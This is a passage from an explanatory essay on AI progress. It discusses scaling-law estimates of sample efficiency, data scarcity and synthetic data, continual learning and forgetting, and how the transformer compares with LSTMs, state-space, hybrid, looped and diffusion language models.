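Patel's own estimate was about ten, because he started from a model that divides its computation between size and data in the best way. By the 2022 constants, Chinchilla did not. At the best division, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more data, which means that the size term is b/a times the data term. An infinite model can therefore let its data term grow by a factor of 1 + b/a, and the number of tokens falls by a factor of

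(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This comes to 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. The formula contains neither N nor D, so the saving in data doesn't depend on the size of the original model. Growing a model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion weights would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about four.

Patel added that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true only if the exponents stay near the measured values. If both exponents were 0.1, an infinitely large model would need about 1,000 times less data.

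Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula's errors are largest where model size and data are most unbalanced. Increasing both together lowers the loss more than two separate terms allow, so they raised the sum of the terms to a power, which was between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main datasets. This power cancels when one compares two models with the same loss, and their main fits imply a saving of about three to eight times.

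All these calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar computation. An infinite model would have even fewer tokens per weight. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers can reach significantly different conclusions depending on how they fit these curves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on dividing computation between model size and training data, but that advice is for models that balance the two, not enormous models trained on little text.

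The curves also assume the standard way of training. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training hugely oversized networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large weight updates. Gwern expects such networks to generalise much more like people. If the method worked, the existing curves would not apply to these networks. For models trained in the usual way, every measured fit suggests that size alone closes very little of a gap of tens of thousands.

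### Evolution and childhood as earlier training

Evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. This weakens the common reply that people start with the results of evolution, while a network starts from random weights. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good built-in rewards, and that most learning still happens within a lifetime.

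Childhood experience explains more of the difference in how much data people and models need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* likens learning to drive to fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise such things as ladders and enemies. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original.

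Patel estimated that sight, hearing and touch bring a child's total data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, the K2 model's training data is only 170 times as large. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, so the quantity of sensory data can't be what makes people learn well.

Steven Byrnes, replying to the LessWrong post, accepted that the driving comparison is unfair but thought the gap was real. He said no known algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

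EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, its average score was 2.4 times the human baseline, although it still did badly on some long games with rare rewards. It learns more from each experience by using extra computation to replay old games and simulate new ones. Byrnes objected to leaving this practice out of the comparison with people, because people usually give up time for new experience when they replay a memory.

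### Learning from the current input

In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill, a researcher at the AI company Baseten, accepts the gap and calls pretraining "grotesque" for the resources it takes. But he argues that the gap is "measuring the wrong loop". Developers pretrain a model before anyone uses it, and one can instead compare how quickly a person and a finished model learn something new.

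A finished model can learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose the input gives two examples of a made-up operation, 3#5 = 11 and 4#2 = 10, and ends with "6#1 =". Attention lets the last position draw on both examples, and later layers can compute the rule, which is to double the first number and add the second, and get 13. Pretraining rewards this ability because many documents introduce their own names and notation, which a model has to pick up to predict the rest of the text.

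By this measure the gap can disappear. GPT-6 Astra learned most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person. The best models may therefore learn quickly when a task is similar enough to what they already know. O'Neill's reply is weaker for skills that take a person months of practice, because that much practice may not fit in one input, and a model loses what it learned from the input when the session ends.

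### When human text runs out

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text contained about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A simple calculation gives a similar date. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If developers split this growth evenly between model size and training data, each doubles every year. A developer that trains on 40 trillion tokens today would then need 320 trillion in three years.

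Developers can also reuse text. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, training on the same text for up to four passes lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. That would delay the shortage by about two years at the same rate of growth.

Synthetic data could help for longer. In a 2026 experiment that the post describes, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of changing grids, each produced by a different random rule, before training it normally on text. It reached the same performance 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained without the grids, and did better than a model that started with ten times as many tokens of extra web text. Since the grids contain no facts about the world, the transformer probably learned a general habit of working out hidden rules from context.

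In 2025, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection and trained a model to write one from the other. The documents this model wrote produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have. The method worked in training runs of up to a trillion tokens, but they tested it only on models with at most 6 billion weights.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that models often learn less well from synthetic data than from human data, and that a mixture of the two often works better than synthetic text alone. Genewein and colleagues think models could overcome a shortage of data by acting in simulations and the real world and learning from the results. Models already learn this way through reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer.

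### Would a shortage of data stop progress?

Poor sample efficiency matters less if a company can spread the cost of training a model over many uses. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent developer would never get a job, but a model has to do so only once, and its copies can then use the skill in billions of sessions. Patel therefore expects companies to earn a great deal from common tasks, but doubts they can prepare models for every unfamiliar problem that comes up in a job.

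Forethought, a research organisation, argues that automated AI researchers could solve the problem by inventing an algorithm that learns from roughly as much data as people need. The automated researchers would need data about AI research, which AI companies produce every day. The new algorithm could then learn other jobs from data that companies could gather in a few months.

Two problems would slow this down. First, models know today's methods from millions of articles and programs, but a method that AI has just invented will have none. Models may therefore understand their own inventions less well than they understand the transformer. Second, companies can now improve their data by copying the best human work, but above that level models would have to produce better examples themselves.

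Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so the intervals still shrink. But this depends on the percentage delay staying the same at every stage. If the delay compounded, so that the second advance took 2.25 times as long and the third 3.4 times, each would take 18 months.

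Forethought makes a fairly good case that a shortage of data about other jobs would not stop automated researchers from inventing a sample-efficient algorithm. It does not make a good case that today's models have the insight to invent one.

### What fixed weights prevent

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. A new employee improves over months by learning which customers complain and which shortcuts cause trouble, but a model with fixed weights starts every session with the same skills. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Parth Asawa of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a coding agent that has to reread the entire codebase each time. Asawa created Continual Learning Bench to measure whether AI systems get better with experience.

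The simplest remedy is a longer input. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, and counting each word as one token, a million-token window would hold about a month of what a person hears and sees. An agent writing 41 tokens a second, the average rate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, would fill it in less than seven hours. The agent then has to shorten the record or keep notes in files, and may leave out something that matters later. In *Continual-ARC*, notes helped two models reuse rules they had seen before but made little difference with new rules.

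Retrieval stores information outside the model. Software splits documents into passages and turns each into a vector. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose vectors best match it and adds them to the model's input. This suits looking up patient histories or answers in a company's internal pages, two examples from AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers. It is less useful for skills like judging which of two research plans will fail, because there may be no single passage that contains the answer.

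### Why new training can erase old skills

Developers could train the weights on each day's work, but new training can erase what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. Developers then train it on a single new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so w₂ stays at 1 while w₁ rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

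Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, and gradient descent would find them if it trained on both together. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with new. But a model that learned from every conversation would have to keep retraining on everything else it had learned.

Another approach is to change only a small part of the network. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a model a large table of memory vectors, from which each token uses only a few. To teach it new facts, they updated only the entries that those facts used unusually often. The model's score on an older set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights and 71% when they trained a small set of added weights. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a test of remembering facts,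 which is easier than getting better at a job.

Models can also update their weights while they read. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a transformer with 3 billion weights whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. It learns from earlier text by training on it while reading. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues prepared the model by simulating this learning on chunks of text and adjusting the starting weights so that it would improve later predictions. They reported that the method benefited from longer texts about as much as full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than full attention at finding one exact detail in a long text. The updates apply to a single text, so the method extends the model's working memory but does not yet give it lasting skills.

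Baseten researchers, including O'Neill, have studied a form of memory intermediate between a model's input and its weights. They try to compress the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens, add new text and compress again, so that an agent's memory stays the same size however long the agent works.

No developer has publicly described a deployed frontier model that makes lasting changes to its own weights during use. Chatbot memory features save text about a user and add it to later inputs. Companies may also train the next release on records of how people used the last one, but the company controls that learning and everyone has to wait for the new version.

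Smaller products have shortened that wait. In 2025 the coding company Cursor said it was retraining its edit-suggestion model on users' acceptances and rejections, producing a new version every couple of hours. The model had one narrow task and an immediate signal of success, and it learned from all users together. To learn each company's work, a frontier model would need separate weights or memory for each customer, and some protection against users who teach it something false or harmful.

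## Whether a different architecture could do the same

The human brain shows that general intelligence needs neither a transformer nor training to predict the next token of text. People reasoned, planned and taught one another for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote anything down. Unlike a transformer, which runs a fixed stack of layers once per token, the brain loops signals back through the same cells, and its connections change while it works.

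The brain and the transformer may still have something in common. Many neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. In 2021 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a modified position encoding closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Perhaps any general intelligence needs some form of prediction, or some way to look up memories by their content. But many designs have those features, so this claim is much weaker than the claim that ASI needs a transformer.

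No brain is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's. But if engineers built a machine that did what one good brain does, they could run many fast copies of it, and a large enough group could meet DeepMind's definition. It is therefore hard to argue that transformers are necessary in principle. The brain is much weaker evidence about whether they are necessary in practice, because nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm or how long engineers would need to find one as good.

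### How far the transformer is ahead of older networks

Another design could be good enough in principle and still need far too much computation. The best-studied comparison is with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 and which was a leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed length. At each token, it updates every entry c of the memory by

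cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where g is the new content, f is the share of the old entry to keep and i is the share of the new content to add. If an entry is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and g is −0.4, the entry becomes 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The network has to fit everything it might need later into this memory, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares LSTMs and transformers trained at several sizes by how far their loss was above its estimated minimum of 1.9. To get within 3.4 of the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. At the amount of computation leading models used in 2017, the transformer's advantage is about 77-fold.

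The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster with scale. Suppose the loss above the minimum is k/Cᵅ, where C is the computation and each design has its own k and α. Reaching an excess loss of ℓ then takes

C = (k/ℓ)^(1/α)

so the design with the smaller α falls further behind as ℓ shrinks. From the two measured gaps, each halving of the excess loss would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 19.

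Gundlach and colleagues also extended the curves to 2023 and estimated that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for a leading model that year, would only match an early transformer trained with 1/352 as many. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the LSTM would have been roughly four years behind. By this estimate, AI would have progressed more slowly without the transformer, and the gap would have widened every year.

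These numbers come from transformers with at most 29 million weights and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion, about 13,000 times as many as the largest of these transformers. Epoch AI objected that the 2023 estimate extends the results by about five orders of magnitude, and that the gap could grow at a different rate at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap.

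They also left out newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM, which Hochreiter helped to design. In 2025, xLSTM's developers reported that models with up to 7 billion weights reached a lower loss than transformers for the same amount of computation. The developers have a stake in the design, but their result suggests that transformers have a large lead over old LSTMs, not over every network that reads one token at a time.

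### Better data against better recipes

To see how much transformers have improved since 2017, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern one and reversed four of the changes. Its loss still fell with scale at almost the same rate. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a later correction in how developers divide computation between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues held that most past gains came from many small changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one new architecture could matter more than years of refinements, but it would be very hard to predict when someone will find it.

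Architecture seems to play a much smaller role in the study that Patel funded with Jerry Han. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

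Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their results do not cover the switch from LSTMs. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since both found only modest gains from later changes to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data the same and compared losses, whereas Patel and Han could not compare losses across datasets and instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Most of these were multiple-choice tests, and they may favour carefully filtered web text.

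Small training runs also miss gains that only appear at scale. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used about 1/1,300 of the computation of a leading model in 2023. Many improvements to the recipe keep enormous runs from breaking down or reduce the computation needed for long inputs, and a small run with short inputs has neither problem. Recipes would therefore look less important in the study than they are for frontier models. Better data, however, may matter less at scale, because junk takes up a smaller share of a large model's capacity.

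*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the transformer made a huge difference, but that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than a factor of ten. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a saving of about 600 times. The post suggests this breakdown:

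| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and the post's author has never trained a language model.

The transformer's growing lead over LSTMs also affects forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, including a factor of 3 from more efficient algorithms. Part of that factor may be the transformer's existing advantage growing as companies spend more on compute. If so, measured progress in algorithms will slow when spending growth slows, unless somebody finds another design whose advantage grows with scale.

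### What the main rivals change

A single pass through a transformer has two limits that other architectures try to relax. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can't track cups through an unlimited series of swaps unless the circuit classes TC0 and NC1 turn out to be equal. It also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token, so long texts take a lot of memory.

| Design | Constraint it relaxes | Does it escape the single-pass limit? |
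|---|---|---|
| State-space and linear-attention models | Memory that grows with the text | Most do not, but some newer versions do |
| Hybrids | The same, in most layers | Only if their other layers do |
| Looped transformers | A fixed number of layers | Only if the number of loops grows with the text |
| Diffusion language models | Writing from left to right | Only by making more passes |

**Linear attention** leaves out the exponential in the attention formula. The network can then combine all earlier keys and values into one table S of fixed size:

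Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

The output at each position is the query times S. Suppose one token has the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 2), and the next has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 7). The table S then has the rows (5, 2) and (3, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns (5, 2) exactly. A third token with the key (1, 1) and the value (4, 4) changes the rows to (9, 6) and (7, 11). The same query now returns (9, 6), the sum of the first and third values. A table with two rows can store values for at most two keys without mixing them.

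State-space models such as Mamba keep a memory of fixed size and let old content fade at a rate that depends on the input. They take little computation to run on long texts but are worse than transformers at exact recall. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy a text that holds more information than the memory does, while a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long texts.

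William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in the same year that Mamba and similar models face the same single-pass limit as transformers. Some newer versions escape this limit because each token can rearrange the memory as well as add to it. For example, multiplying the memory by the matrix I − 2uᵀu, where I is the identity matrix and u = (1, −1)/√2, exchanges its first two entries, which is the same operation as swapping two cups. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues found in 2024 that networks with such updates can follow a long series of swaps in one pass. The software can still train them in parallel by combining the updates in pairs, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the text, so the proof about a fixed depth does not apply.

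**Hybrids** use full attention in a few layers, for exact recall, and layers that need less computation elsewhere. They have the best large-scale results of any rival to the transformer. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has 48 billion weights and uses full attention in one layer out of four. Moonshot reported that it did better than an otherwise similar transformer when both had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and that it needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a hybrid with 397 billion weights and the same ratio of layers.

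The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid model with 456 billion weights in January 2025, then returned to full attention for its next generation that October. It explained that its hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but turned out to be worse at complex multi-step reasoning once the models were larger. Small tests can therefore make an alternative design look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could also look worse in small tests but perform better at scale, in which case researchers might never find out.

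**Looped transformers** run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Four loops through 24 layers give 96 layers of computation in sequence with 24 layers' worth of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer can solve the swap problem in one pass if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the text length. With a fixed number of loops, it is just a deeper transformer. The largest well-documented example, Ouro, is still small, with 2.6 billion weights. It was released in October 2025 after training on 7.7 trillion tokens, and its developers reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. Looping saves mostly memory, because each loop takes as much computation as the same number of separate layers.

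All these designs normally learn by next-token prediction. If one of them led to superintelligence, it would show that the standard transformer was unnecessary, but next-token training could still be necessary.

### Writing without a fixed order

**Diffusion language models** change the training as well. In the most common kind, the software hides a random share r of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to fill them in from the tokens on both sides. The loss is

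−(1/r) Σ log p(tᵢ | visible tokens)

with the sum over the hidden tokens. If the software hides "lost" and "keys" in "Anna lost her keys", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, the loss is (1.61 + 1.39)/0.5 = 6.0. To write, the model starts with a block of hidden tokens and fills in several at a time over a number of rounds. It can fill in the easiest ones first, which might help with problems like the path-star graph, where the last steps are easier to find than the first.

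Google DeepMind released a large open model of this type in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, the model has 25.2 billion weights, works on 256 tokens in parallel and can write more than 1,100 tokens a second on the H100, a data-centre chip. It is still a transformer, although its attention can use later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Filling in several tokens at once makes a diffusion model faster but leaves fewer sequential steps for computing each block. Suppose a model with 30 layers fills a block of 256 tokens in 16 rounds. The result can depend on at most 480 layers in sequence, while a model that wrote the tokens one by one would have used 7,680. Tokens picked in the same round may also fail to fit together. After "She flew to", the model might combine "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". More rounds reduce both problems but make the model slower.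 Over a long answer, a diffusion model can still build up as many sequential steps as it needs, because each block can use the blocks before it.

Diffusion language models are fairly good evidence that left-to-right prediction is unnecessary for ordinary language ability. LLaDA, a 2025 model with 8 billion weights, learned only by filling in hidden tokens, and its developers reported results comparable to those of Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. The evidence is weaker at larger scale. LLaDA 2.0 has 100 billion weights, but its developers made it by converting a model already trained on next-token prediction, so much of its ability may come from that earlier training.

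Diffusion training could become more attractive as text runs out. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models kept learning from the same text for up to about 100 passes, compared with about four for next-token models. The diffusion models needed more computation, but that may be worthwhile when computation grows faster than the supply of text.

A diffusion model still learns to predict tokens that people wrote, so any limit on what a model can learn from human text would also apply to it. JEPA is a larger departure because it predicts representations instead of tokens, though it too usually uses a transformer.

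### Did the transformer win because it suits the chips?

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer fits this description well, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices and a transformer in training processes every position of a text at once. An LSTM needs its output from one token before it can process the next, so a 4,096-token text takes 4,096 small steps in a row, which may leave most of the chip idle.

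Better use of hardware cannot be the whole explanation for the transformer's lead. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than time, so their comparison did not penalize LSTMs for leaving a chip idle. The LSTMs still needed far more operations than the transformers. The transformer's lead would have been even larger if they had measured time on real chips.

Hardware may have had a larger indirect effect. Because transformers ran well on the available chips, thousands of researchers spent years finding good settings and writing fast software for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that one program, FlashAttention, made some training setups three times as fast without changing the number of operations. A rival architecture without such software can lose a comparison even if its design is as good. But the inventors of Mamba and linear attention wrote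 versions that run well on the same chips. The chips are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for designs that must work in many small steps, as the brain may do.

In May 2026, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, who both helped invent the transformer, debated these questions with Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway. The panel was not a fair sample of expert opinion, because Pathway, which staged the event, sells a rival design, and Liquid AI sells models that replace much of the attention with a simpler operation.

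Jones had said the previous October that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers. He argued that money and competition push researchers towards small variations on one design, much as they kept adjusting recurrent networks just before the transformer made that work obsolete. This reasonably explains why a better design might go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that one exists. Pathway's alternative, Dragon Hatchling, matched transformers like GPT-2 in the company's 2025 tests of models with up to a billion weights. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer already had a large advantage over the LSTM at a thirtieth of that size, so a tie at a billion weights is a weak reason to switch.

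Switching to a somewhat better architecture would still be expensive. A company would have to rewrite its software, repeat years of tuning, and risk a huge training run on a design that nobody has tested at that scale. Halving the computation might not justify the expense and risk, but an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's did, would soon justify them.

### What the companies have disclosed

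The leading companies have published little about the architecture of their newest models, though people often credit the results of 2026 to transformers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) described the model as a transformer with a mixture of experts. It said that changes to the architecture had contributed to a large improvement over earlier Gemini models, but did not specify the changes. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

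OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described it as a "Transformer-style model" but gave almost no other details of its design. Outsiders know even less about GPT-6 Astra. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the sources of the data and the later training towards Anthropic's intended values, but does not name an architecture. The best evidence about Anthropic is indirect and comes from a 2025 essay, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which Amodei referred to "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use".

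Developers of open models have to reveal more about their designs, because anyone can inspect the weights. One version of Google's open Gemma 4 feeds text, images and sound into what Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* calls a single decoder-only transformer, a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. But the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and a company's closed models may be designed differently from its open ones.

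OpenAI evidently thinks it can still gain from research on architecture. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* says he leads OpenAI's architecture research. The Information reported that he will both explore new designs and keep developing the transformer, according to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*.

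The models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are probably transformers in the broad sense, since the last designs their makers described were. It is much less certain that they use full attention in every layer or a fixed number of layers for each token. Alibaba replaced the attention in three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers, and outsiders know this because Alibaba published the model. OpenAI or Anthropic could have made the same change without telling anyone.
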